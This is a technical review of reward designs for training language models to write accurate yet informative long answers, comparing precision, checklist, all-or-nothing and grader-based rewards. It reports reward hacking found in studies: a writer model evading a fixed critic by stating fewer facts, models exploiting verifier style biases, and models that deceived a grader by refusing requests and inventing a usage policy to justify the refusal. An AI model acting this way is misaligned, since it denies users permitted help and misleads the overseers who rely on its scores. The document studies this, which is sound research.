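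The paper instead proposes having a model label the steps in its thinking passage as reliable or unreliable and build its answer from the reliable ones. It reports precision, VeriScore's capped estimate of recall, and F1, which combines the two. The table shows the averages over five benchmarks before and after training with the combined reward.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
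| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% → 54.4% | 63.2% → 73.5% | 55.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% → 63.0% | 67.7% → 80.6% | 61.5 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% → 55.5% | 75.0% → 73.4% | 60.6 → 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 60.3% | 79.4% → 78.0% | 65.6 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 64.9% | 79.9% → 81.1% | 67.5 → 69.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model allows the closest comparison with Chen and colleagues' results. Its answers became much more detailed but no more precise, whereas their main model gained 23 points of precision. The smaller Llama model gained detail but lost some precision. The two smaller Qwen models barely changed, and the largest improved slightly on both measures. The Qwen models could already reason before the training, while the team first had to teach the Llama models to write a thinking passage. The Llama models also started with lower recall, so they had more room to add facts.

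The largest increase in detail was again on Factory-Hard. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's recall there rose from 59.8% to 84.4%, but its precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. Chen and colleagues had seen both rise sharply on the same benchmark.

The reason the results differ is unclear because *Only Say What You Know* does not report the weights λ and μ, how long the baseline was trained or which model judged relevance. A large λ or a short run could produce more detail without more precision. The paper also uses a slightly different formula, with plain precision instead of the smoothed version, and the usual form of GRPO, in which small differences in reward can have more effect. Teams also have less reason to carefully tune a baseline that they are comparing with their own method.

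## Other ways to protect informativeness: required points and all-or-nothing accuracy

Neither a count of supported claims nor a grader's preference specifies which facts an answer should include. Some developers have therefore written a checklist for every question and rewarded the model for covering it. Others have stopped rewarding detail and reward only answers in which a verifier finds no errors. They rely on a penalty for moving away from the starting model to keep answers detailed.

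### A checklist for each question

In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), Wang and colleagues tested checklists as well as their own version of the detail and relevance rewards. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the points a full answer should include and mark each point as required or optional. GPT-OSS-120B then merges the two lists, removes duplicates, orders the points by importance and keeps at most 25. A point is required if either model marked it that way. Where a reference text exists, such as a Wikipedia article for a biography, each point comes with evidence from it.

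A grader reads the answer and labels each point as covered or missing. If any required point is missing, the score is

coverage = 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points)

If the answer covers every required point, the score is

coverage = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points)

or simply 0.8 when the list has no optional points.

Suppose the checklist for the question about Bellevue Hospital has five required points and four optional ones. An answer that covers four required points and all four optional ones scores 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64, because optional points count only when all the required ones are covered. Adding the missing required point raises the score to 1. An answer with all five required points and only one optional point scores 0.85.

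This avoids several problems with counting claims. Giving the hospital's address twice earns credit only once, and an answer about Leon Wildes that drifts into immigration law would cover few points on a list about Wildes. The checklist also limits the credit available for each question, so if the year is the only point listed for the first Moon landing, nine extra facts about the mission earn nothing.

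But the list may be a poor guide. Half of the training questions came from WildChat and had no reference text, so their checklists depended on the two models' own knowledge. *Beyond Precision* criticises evaluation methods that work out the expected facts from the question alone, since open-ended questions often don't specify everything relevant. Its own metric takes the facts from source documents and weights them by importance. The merging rule also lets one model make a point required that the other listed as optional, and an answer that omits it then gets no credit for any optional point. In a pilot with 75 questions, the merged lists covered the content of answers from a varied set of other models. This suggests the lists leave out little, but it doesn't test whether the required points are essential.

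### What the checklist reward changed

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) on 4,000 prompts. For each model, only the reward differed between runs. In the formulas below, G is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer is supported and 0 otherwise, C is the coverage score, F is the number of supported sentences, and R is 1 if a grader prefers the answer to the base model's.

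| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | G |
| Accuracy, detail and relevance | G + 0.1 · log(1 + F) + 0.1 · R |
| Accuracy and checklist | 0.5 · G + 0.5 · C |
| Accuracy, checklist and relevance | 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · R |
| Checklist | C |

In the next two tables, the first three columns of results are averages over four tests: questions about supplied documents (FACTS Grounding), LongFact, and biographies with and without the Wikipedia article. "Error-free" means that the graders found no unsupported or contradicted sentence. The number of factual sentences includes false ones. The last two columns cover tasks unlike the training prompts. CL-bench uses checklists to score how well a model applies material it has just been given, and the creative-writing figure is the share of prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the model's text to that of a fixed comparison model.

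| Qwen3-4B | Error-free answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Accuracy | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy and checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Accuracy, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
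| Checklist | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Error-free answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Accuracy | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Accuracy, detail and relevance | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy and checklist | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
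| Accuracy, checklist and relevance | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Checklist | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

Training on accuracy alone cut coverage by about a quarter on Qwen and by more than half on DeepSeek. It also roughly halved Qwen's creative-writing score, although none of the accuracy training was about fiction. Coverage would probably have fallen further without a penalty for answers too short to judge, which the team added because answers became much shorter within a few steps in early runs with the DeepSeek model.

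Wang and colleagues favour the mix of accuracy, checklist and relevance because it was the only reward that beat the base model on error-free answers, CL-bench and creative writing for both Qwen and DeepSeek. On Qwen, the detail-and-relevance reward came close. It also beat the base model on error-free answers and CL-bench, and was only 0.2 points below it in creative writing. The checklist made a much clearer difference on DeepSeek. Training on accuracy and the checklist together produced about as many error-free answers as training on accuracy alone, with more than twice the coverage.

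Two of the DeepSeek rows in the paper's main table are probably swapped. The appendix gives results for each of the four tests, and the averages of its figures for the accuracy reward match the main table's row for accuracy, detail and relevance, and vice versa. The discussion also attributes a CL-bench score of 1.7% to the detail-and-relevance reward, but the main table lists it for accuracy alone. If the appendix is right, adding detail and relevance lowered coverage from 0.223 to 0.163 and factual sentences from 8.9 to 8.6. Whichever is right, answers with the two additions still had fewer than half of the base model's 19.4 factual sentences. The appendix's averages for the three-part mix on DeepSeek also differ from the main table's, with 45.1% of answers error-free and coverage at 0.436.

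### Why the detail-and-relevance run is not a replication

These results provide little evidence about Chen and colleagues' original reward, because Wang and colleagues replaced fractional precision with the all-or-nothing term G. Under the original reward, one unsupported claim in a 40-claim answer lowers the reward by about two hundredths of a point. With G, it lowers the reward by a whole point if the rest of the answer is correct, and has no effect if the answer already contains an error.

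The detail term therefore works differently too. Suppose an answer has probability P of being error-free, and the model could add a sentence that has probability p of being supported. If errors are independent, an original calculation gives the change in expected reward from accuracy and detail as

−P(1 − p) + 0.1 · p · ln((F + 2)/(F + 1))

If an answer already has ten supported sentences and a 90% chance of being error-free, the extra sentence raises the expected reward only if p is above 99%. If the answer has just a 1% chance of being error-free, p need only be above about 53%. The detail term therefore has almost no effect on answers the model can get right, and it encourages guessing on subjects the model knows poorly. With fractional precision, a single error doesn't cause such a sharp drop in reward.

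The additions helped Qwen more than this calculation predicts. The number of factual sentences roughly doubled on three of the four tests, including the one with questions about supplied documents, where 81% of answers had been error-free. The relevance reward may have caused some of that increase.

### How to read the coverage and accuracy scores

The averages understate how well the detail-and-relevance reward did on Qwen. On biographies written without the Wikipedia article, the base model's coverage was 0.388, but every trained version scored below 0.05, including the one trained only to cover the checklist. A loss that large under every reward is unlikely to be due to any one of them. On the other three tests, average coverage was 0.483 for the base model, 0.433 after training on accuracy, 0.545 with detail and relevance, and 0.653 with the three-part mix. So detail and relevance ended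 up above the base model, and the checklist still came out well ahead. (Most of the rise from 0.483 to 0.545 comes from one of the two graders, which gave the base model unusually low marks on biographies written with the article.)

The checklist rewards trained the models to raise coverage, so we should expect high scores on it. CL-bench is a somewhat more independent test, but it also uses checklists. The creative-writing result, where a grader chose between whole texts, is the best evidence that the training taught something broader.

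The error-free share is biased against long answers. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as collapsing under the checklist-only reward. On questions about supplied documents, Qwen's error-free share fell from 43.7% to 25.1%, but its answers also tripled in length, from 9.5 factual sentences to 28.4. If errors were independent and equally likely in every sentence, those figures would imply that about 8% of sentences were unsupported in the base model and about 5% after checklist training. The same estimate is about 4% after training with the accuracy reward alone and 3.5% with the three-part mix. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that much of the collapse reflects length. The longer answers would still contain more errors in total.

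Long answers may also be unwelcome. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), researchers at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon found that models trained on checklist coverage wrote more complete but wordier answers, with more unnecessary or false material. One such model won only 10.6% of comparisons with its base model on the medical benchmark RubricHub-Medical, and 22.1% on HealthBench. The team then added a precision term that credits a part of an answer only if it is correct and necessary, using the checklist to judge what is necessary. Coverage stayed about the same, the answers got shorter, and the win rates rose to 68.0% and 74.1%.

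This fits Wang and colleagues' results, where the checklist worked best alongside an accuracy term. It goes further than their rewards, which penalize false sentences but not unnecessary true ones, so a model can cover the checklist by including everything that might be on it.

### Checklists of what the model already knows

A checklist written by stronger models can include facts that a small model has never learned and can cover only by guessing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at Baidu, avoids this by building each checklist from the base model's own answers. The model answers a question eight times, and a program extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The team then removes duplicates and minor points from the supported claims, and the rest form the checklist. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the checklists averaged 11 items.

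During training, another model compares the answer with the list and labels each item as consistent, contradictory or missing. The recall reward is the share of items labelled consistent, so contradicting an item earns no more than omitting it. The full reward also includes terms for accuracy, general quality and excessive length.

The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B this way and tested it on LongFact. The model's capped recall, the number of supported claims divided by 64, up to a maximum of 1, rose from 0.403 to 0.668. GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the starting model's 79.3% of the time. When the training rewarded only factual precision, recall was 0.406 and GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers only 29.6% of the time.

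The same study also combined precision with a simple count of claims. This version reached a recall of 0.652 and won 70.3% of comparisons. Most of the gain over precision alone therefore came from rewarding quantity in some form, and the checklist and its accompanying terms added less. Recall here measures detail rather than coverage of the right points, so the test may understate the checklist's contribution.

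### Rewarding only answers without contradictions

By contrast, Chen, Asai and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward with no term for detail, relevance or length, which they call Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). They collected factual prompts from WildChat and stored up to ten web pages for each. During training, a verifier, Qwen3-32B, compares each answer with passages from those pages. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one. The verifier is instructed not to count omissions as errors.

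Each extra claim is another chance to lose the all-or-nothing reward, so on its own this reward favours short answers. But it has one advantage over a reward for precision, because filler can't make up for a mistake. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 50%, and adding ten safe generalities raises that to 67%. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the padded answer still earns zero if one of its claims is contradicted.

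The protection for detail comes from a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β)

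With a reward of 0 or 1, training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same number, so a detailed correct answer that was twice as likely as a brief correct one before training is still twice as likely afterwards. A fractional reward changes that ratio. With β at 0.1, for example, if one answer scores 0.2 more than another, its probability relative to the other grows about sevenfold, even if the extra score comes from padding.

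Chen, Asai and colleagues present a theoretical result that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. The average answer can still become less detailed. Suppose a model writes a long biography half the time and a short one half the time, and 20% of the long ones pass the check compared with 60% of the short ones. If training keeps only the passing answers, in their original proportions, 25% will be long and 75% short. Even perfect training would therefore shorten answers on subjects the model knows poorly.

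### Fewer claims, about as many correct ones

The results on Qwen3-8B match that expectation. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims fell from about 21 per biography to 5.

Biographies are a favourable case for an all-or-nothing reward, because most of the model's claims about people were false before training. When most claims are already correct, training can remove fewer false claims and risks losing more correct ones. In Wang and colleagues' density-penalty study, Qwen3-4B lost nearly half of its correct claims on LongFact under an all-or-nothing reward. That reward was stricter than the one used for biographies, so the two results are not directly comparable.

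Chen, Asai and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to test whether the answers were still useful. In AlpacaEval, a grader compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. The table shows the win rate, corrected for length, and the average share of incorrect claims in biographies and in answers about other real-world subjects.

| Model and reward | Incorrect claims | AlpacaEval win rate |
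|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, all-or-nothing | 37.7% | 43.0% |

On the larger model, the two rewards removed similar numbers of errors, but the one based on VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it by 0.8. The VeriScore drop was this large even though the team stopped that training after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to limit harm to other abilities. The gap was narrower on the smaller model, where the VeriScore reward lowered the score by only 3.3 points.

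On short questions, the model became more accurate by declining to answer many of them. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about subjects of varying popularity. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by less than 15% in relative terms. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Training had therefore not removed knowledge from the model, which was declining some questions it could have answered correctly along with many it would have gotten wrong.

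### What the VeriScore comparison leaves out

The VeriScore baseline rewarded the share of supported claims and had no detail term or relevance reward. The comparison is therefore between the all-or-nothing reward and a kind of accuracy training that Chen and colleagues had already found inadequate. In their experiments, adding the relevance reward to precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. A similar addition might have recovered some or all of the VeriScore baseline's losses on AlpacaEval.

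The results support the all-or-nothing reward over VeriScore alone, but don't show whether it is better than the combined reward. A fair test would train the same model with each reward, then compare the number of correct claims and a grader's preferences. *Only Say What You Know* includes both rewards as baselines, but its main scores, precision and capped recall, don't measure how useful an answer is.

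Chen, Asai and colleagues tested two variants that did not require the whole answer to be free of contradictions. Neither worked, which helps to explain the team's result. The first gave an answer 1 if its VeriScore precision was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This also made answers less useful, so a yes-or-no reward is not enough by itself. One likely reason is that padding can still lift an answer over the threshold. The second rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. This removed the penalty for claims the search had failed to settle, but the model learned to add true statements of little relevance, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

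### When the penalty is too weak

The all-or-nothing reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a flawless biography, so only the KL penalty preserves detail. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this by varying β, the weight of that penalty. The model's answers stayed informative at 0.003, but at 0.001 they became short and uninformative, though they rarely contained errors, and its AlpacaEval win rate dropped.

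The theory of the ideal solution doesn't predict this difference. With β at 0.003, the formula multiplies the odds of a passing answer by e^333, or about 10^145, and with β at 0.001 by even more. At either value, the ideal model would almost never fail the check and would keep the original mix of passing answers. The collapse must therefore come from how actual training falls short of the ideal.

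*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) argues that without a KL penalty, a model that always passes gets the same score whether it keeps the full range of correct answers or repeats a single one. A small penalty favours the full range in theory, but a real model usually can't reproduce that range exactly while avoiding all the failing answers. Training therefore involves a tradeoff between staying close to the original mix of answers and passing more often, and a weaker penalty shifts the balance towards passing.

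Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One model stays close to the original mix of passing outputs and passes 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and passes 98% of the time. Given the probabilities in the example, the second model scores higher when β is below about 0.064. Dymetman was writing about the loss of variety in models trained on problems with checkable answers. In factual writing, short or vague outputs pass most reliably, so the same process would lead to the answers that Chen, Asai and colleagues saw when β was 0.001.

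This makes β as important here as λ and μ are in the combined reward. A threefold change in β turned a good result into a bad one, and the safe value may differ for another model or verifier. Developers who use this reward therefore need to measure informativeness separately when choosing β, because the reward doesn't measure it.

The KL penalty may also help explain why accuracy-only training went so much worse in *From Refuse to Richness*. Wang and colleagues don't list one among their training settings, and their reward rejected unsupported sentences as well as contradicted ones. Either difference would push the model harder towards saying less.

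### A critic that looks for one mistake

Another way to approximate an all-or-nothing reward is to check only the claim most likely to be wrong. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, called a critic, to pick that claim from each answer, and a verifier checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns the reward; otherwise, the model that wrote the answer does. If a good critic can't find a false claim, the answer is probably correct throughout. The verifier also has far fewer claims to check than if it checked the whole answer.

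This preserved detail only if the critic kept learning. Before training, Qwen3-4B's eight-sentence biographies contained an average of 19.6 correct and 12.1 incorrect facts. After training with a fixed critic, they contained 17.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect facts. With a critic that trained alongside the writer, they contained 21.6 correct and 4.8 incorrect. Precision was almost identical, at 82.5% with the fixed critic and 81.7% with the other, so a developer who looked only at precision would have slightly preferred the fixed critic, even though its biographies stated fewer facts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the writer learned to evade the fixed critic, partly by stating fewer facts.

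The prompt also helped keep answers informative, because it set the number of sentences and so the model could not stop early. In the same setup, Tian and colleagues' method of training on factual precision also raised the number of correct facts, to 20.7. Fixing the length is an easy safeguard when the developer knows how long an answer should be, though it doesn't stop a model from filling the sentences with vaguer statements.

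## How far the results depend on the grader and its prompt

Language models produce most of the rewards and test scores in these studies. They extract claims, verify them, choose between answers and mark checklists. The published gains could therefore depend on the wording of the grader's prompt, which model is the grader, and whether it compares answers, rates them or gives a yes-or-no verdict. They could also depend on who evaluates the finished model. Few studies deliberately varied any of these, and some of those that did reported no figures.

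### How much one verdict can change

A relevance reward of 0.1 can matter even when the precision term is around 0.7, because GRPO compares an answer only with the others in its group, and the differences within a group can be smaller than 0.1. In the table's original example, λ is 0, μ is 0.1, and the grader rates only answer B above the base model's.

| Answer | Smoothed precision | Advantage from precision alone | Reward with the verdict | Advantage with the verdict |
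|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.01 | 0.70 | −0.015 |
| B | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.76 | +0.045 |
| C | 0.72 | +0.03 | 0.72 | +0.005 |
| D | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.68 | −0.035 |

Adding the verdict changes answer B from the one training discourages most to the one it reinforces most, even though B is the least precise of the four. Answer A goes from slightly encouraged to slightly discouraged without any change in its own score.

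A verdict matters less when the answers differ more in precision. If their smoothed precision were 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, a win for the worst answer would only bring it level with the next one, and training would still discourage both. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the four answers usually differed. Their DPO data give a rough idea, since about 3,700 of 4,000 prompts had two answers of similar length whose precision differed by more than 0.1. But they chose each pair from ten answers, and four answers would usually span a smaller range.

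Random mistakes by the grader do limited harm, because over thousands of comparisons they favour no particular kind of answer. A consistent bias is more serious. Suppose the grader favours bold headings, so that adding them raises an answer's chance of winning by 24 percentage points. That adds 0.024 to the expected reward, about as much as turning one unsupported claim into a supported one in a 40-claim answer, and adding headings is much easier.

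Some of a grader's consistent preferences cancel out because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. For example, Chen and colleagues' prompt always labels the trained model's answer A and the grader's own answer B. A preference for B would make all four answers in a group less likely to win, so its main effect would be to reduce the number of groups with mixed verdicts. A preference can steer training only if it concerns something that varies within the group, such as layout, tone or the amount of background.

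### The wording of the prompt

Chen and colleagues published one relevance prompt and acknowledge that "alternative prompt designs exist", but they report no comparison with another wording. They therefore show the 10.9-point rise in win rate for only one prompt. A prompt that asked only whether an answer addresses the question might have removed more digressions and improved general appeal less, or it might have made no difference.

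The prompt's wording may have affected the density penalty that Wang and colleagues used. The scale in their paper penalizes only thin answers, but the prompt in their appendix also marks down verbose ones. Its completeness score runs from 0 to 2, with 2 reserved for a "complete, clear, and concise explanation". An "overly verbose" answer gets 1, the same as one with too little detail.

Wang and colleagues probably converted this score into the density penalty, because the prompt has no other score with three levels. If so, a long answer could lose 0.1 for wordiness while a short, tidy one could avoid the penalty, which would fit poorly with a reward meant to make answers fuller. This is an inference from comparing the two descriptions, and they did not test other wordings. The prompt is also unlikely to be the main reason their models said less, since the density penalty was small.

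The same prompt tells the grader to be "extremely strict" in checking every sentence against the evidence before it scores completeness. A grader that has just listed several unsupported sentences may then mark the answer down for completeness too. This would be a halo effect, and a separate prompt for each score would reduce the risk.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on wording in *Long-form RewardBench*, a benchmark for graders of long answers. For most of its tasks, they had GPT-4o write scoring criteria for each question and score the answers against them. They then grouped one answer with three lower-scoring ones, and kept the group only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the first was the best. Later they asked various graders, including GPT-4o, to pick the best of the four.

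GPT-4o picked the answer it had earlier scored highest in only 46.5% of the groups of answers to general questions. The figure was between 56.9% and 59.6% for chat, writing and answers that drew on retrieved documents. Random choice would give 25%. Huang and colleagues present these figures as GPT-4o's accuracy, but they also roughly measure how consistent its choices were under different instructions. They are only a rough measure because the procedure changed along with the wording, and the two steps may have used different versions of GPT-4o. Still, they give reason to doubt that a grader would prefer the same answers under any sensible prompt.

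The grading criterion in the prompt can matter even more. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained models using only a grader's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality as the reward. The table compares this with their all-or-nothing reward.

| Share of incorrect claims in long answers | Before training | Quality rating | All-or-nothing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 65.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 68.1% | 37.7% |

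Training on the quality rating made both models less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the quality grader's score by only 0.1. The training also did little to make the models' answers more appealing in general. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval went from 54.7% to 55.0%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 87.2% to 82.2%.

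This comparison shows the danger of relying on a grader's judgment of quality to keep answers accurate. It does not isolate the effect of wording, because the verifier behind the all-or-nothing reward was also given evidence and produced a yes-or-no output. In Xilun Chen and colleagues' combined reward, the grader has far less influence, and adding it to the precision term lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

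### The choice of grader model

In preliminary runs, Wang and colleagues got worse results when they trained with Gemini-Flash as the grader than with GPT-OSS-120B. They describe GPT-OSS-120B as a stricter and more effective judge of answers about supplied documents, despite its tendency to hallucinate. They give no figures for the comparison and say they did not study the choice of grader systematically.

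Their explanation is plausible. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a lenient checker gives full marks to answers that contain errors, so training does not push the model to remove the errors the checker misses. But a checker so strict that it rejects true claims can train the model to leave them out, which matters in a study where answers became much shorter.

A more capable or better-known model is not necessarily a better grader. On the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter reward model that outputs only a score reached 74.9% accuracy, about the same as GPT-4.1 (74.6%) and well above GPT-4o (60.9%). GPT-4o's result matters here because the win rates that Xilun Chen and colleagues report are based on its preferences. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is not a guide to current graders.

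Developers also can't choose a grader from benchmark scores alone. In a controlled study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated one strong model's judgments as correct and trained smaller graders to imitate them. Some reasoned before scoring, and others scored directly. The team then used each grader to train other models.

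After this preparation, the two kinds of grader differed much less in how well they matched the strong model on a fixed set of answers, but training with them produced very different results. Models trained with the non-reasoning graders kept earning higher rewards from those graders while their scores from the strong model began to fall. Models trained with the reasoning graders also scored highly with the strong model.

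A grader can do well on a fixed test of ordinary answers and still have a weakness that shows up in training, because training pushes the model toward answers the grader overrates. The study used general requests rather than factual questions, and the grader supplied the whole reward, so the results don't show how a different grader would perform in the combined reward. They do suggest that the only reliable way to compare graders for training is to train with them.

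### Comparisons, ratings and yes-or-no verdicts

Chen, Asai and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of the verifier's output format. They kept the same verifier and most of the prompt but replaced the verdict of 0 or 1 with a score from 0 to 10 for the verifier's confidence that the answer was free of factual errors. A score of 0 to 2 meant the verifier was very confident there was an error, 5 meant it was uncertain, and 8 to 10 meant it was very confident there was none. The model learned to exploit the verifier's bias towards certain styles of response.

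GRPO makes this kind of exploitation easy. In an example made up for this report, all eight answers in a group are free of errors, and the verifier rates seven of them 9 and one 10, perhaps because that one sounds more assured. With yes-or-no verdicts, all eight would earn 1 and every advantage would be zero. With ratings, the answer rated 10 gets an advantage of 2.65, because the usual version of GRPO, which this team used, divides by the standard deviation. The only correct answer in a group of eight would get the same advantage from a yes-or-no reward, so a slight difference in tone can count as much as a difference in correctness.

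A reward with many possible values doesn't always cause trouble, though. Wang and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing accuracy reward with the share of supported claims and found little difference. The share gave slightly higher accuracy per claim, with less of an advantage for whole answers. Style affects this share less than it affects a confidence rating, because it matters only if it changes which claims the checker extracts or accepts. However, the comparison covered only accuracy, and Chen, Asai and colleagues found that rewarding the share of supported claims lowered AlpacaEval scores, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

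Comparing answers has a different weakness. Huang and colleagues had the same models either pick the best answer or rate each answer separately.

| Grader | Picking the best answer | Rating each answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |

The ratings did worse largely because graders often gave several answers the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie with the best answer as a mistake. In GRPO, a tie would be harmless because it would create no difference between the tied answers. Xilun Chen and colleagues' prompt instead forces the grader to pick a winner, even when only a trivial feature separates two answers. If the trained model's answer is about as good as the base model's, whether it earns the extra 0.1 may depend on little more than presentation.

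Small models fine-tuned as graders can depend on the format even more. One of them, Selene-1-Mini, gave unusable output in 7.9% of cases when picking the best answer and in 71.2% when rating answers. Developers who change the format may therefore need to change the grader too.

### Testing with a different grader

Chen and colleagues respond to the concern about overfitting by noting that they used different graders and versions of VeriScore for training and testing. They call the change of version "partial evidence" that the model did not simply overfit to one checker, and they take the GPT-4o results as a sign that the method is fairly stable across graders.

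The relevance reward also raised the model's win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers using AlpacaEval's template. This is some evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of the small grader used in training.

Agreement between the two graders does not rule out shared biases. Both are language models that judge an answer without evidence to check it against, and both may favour the same layout or confident tone. A model that learned to raise its score from one grader through layout or tone would probably score higher with the other too. This problem is greater for the two versions of VeriScore, which have even more in common.

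In an extreme case of this problem, the models that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning graders earned high scores from the strong model by writing answers that deceived it. They learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. This strategy also fooled a different grader on a public benchmark. One of the models that learned it started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Xilun Chen and colleagues also used as their base model.

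That trick would not increase the combined reward. A refusal with no supported claims scores zero for precision and at most 0.1 for relevance, while an ordinary answer scores around 0.7. The more realistic risk is that the model learns to present its answers in a way that raises graders' scores without changing the claims.

GPT-4o probably overlooks some factual errors when grading long answers. This would favor the base model, whose answers contained about twice as many unsupported claims as the main trained model's. Huang and colleagues planted factual errors in long answers and tested whether GPT-4o preferred otherwise identical versions without them. It did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but worse on longer ones, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those near the beginning or end.

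Amatya and colleagues scored the answers of every model in their comparison with every method's reward. The model they had trained with the combined reward did worse than the untrained model on all four of the other methods' rewards, significantly so on three. This is weak evidence about the quality of its answers, because that training run was short and the other rewards partly measure format, length or brevity. But it shows that a model can do better on one automatic reward for factuality and worse on others.

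Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B both to train their models and to verify claims on FACTS Grounding, so the grader in that test was not independent of training. They used a different grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, for LongFact and FActScore. After training, MiMo-7B's share of error-free answers rose by 47 points on FACTS Grounding but by only 11 on LongFact. Qwen3-4B gained 35 and 37 points, so the larger gain on FACTS Grounding did not appear in both models. The tasks also differ, since only FACTS Grounding supplies the document. Rechecking the FACTS Grounding answers with Gemini would show how much of the gain depends on the grader.

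Chen and colleagues did not include any human evaluation. Its main benefit would be a more independent check, because people's mistakes are less likely to match those of the grader used in training. A useful human study would need several raters per answer, because people don't always agree. Amatya and colleagues' two labellers agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim 78% of the time, and on whether a claim was relevant 84% of the time. VeriScore's verdicts on support matched one labeller's 80% of the time and the other's 75% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

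### How evaluation choices changed the reproduction's scores

Amatya and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the evaluation. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed the judge for short questions, the number of facts that counts as complete, or the evidence used to check claims. The middle row of the table comes from their first run, which left out the relevance reward.

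| What they changed | Untrained model | Model trained with the method |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA judge, from GPT-4o to GPT-OSS-120B | 41.6% → 46.6% correct | 23.1% → 29.4% correct |
| Supported claims needed for full recall in a biography, from 5 to 29 | F1 of 0.442 → 0.331 | F1 of 0.464 → 0.347 |
| Evidence for biographies, from web search to the person's Wikipedia article | 35.1% → 14.0% precision | 34.2% → significantly above the untrained model's precision |

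They conclude that each of these choices moved the results more than any training method did, which is true of the improvements but not of the largest losses. No method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by more than two points, while changing the judge raised most models' scores by three to six. But the combined-reward model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 18.5 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 17.2 with GPT-OSS-120B, so the large loss appears with either judge.

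A change that shifts every model's score by the same amount does not affect comparisons between models, so a change in ranking matters more. The new judge changed up to a third of the individual TruthfulQA labels, but the two models with large losses remained far behind.

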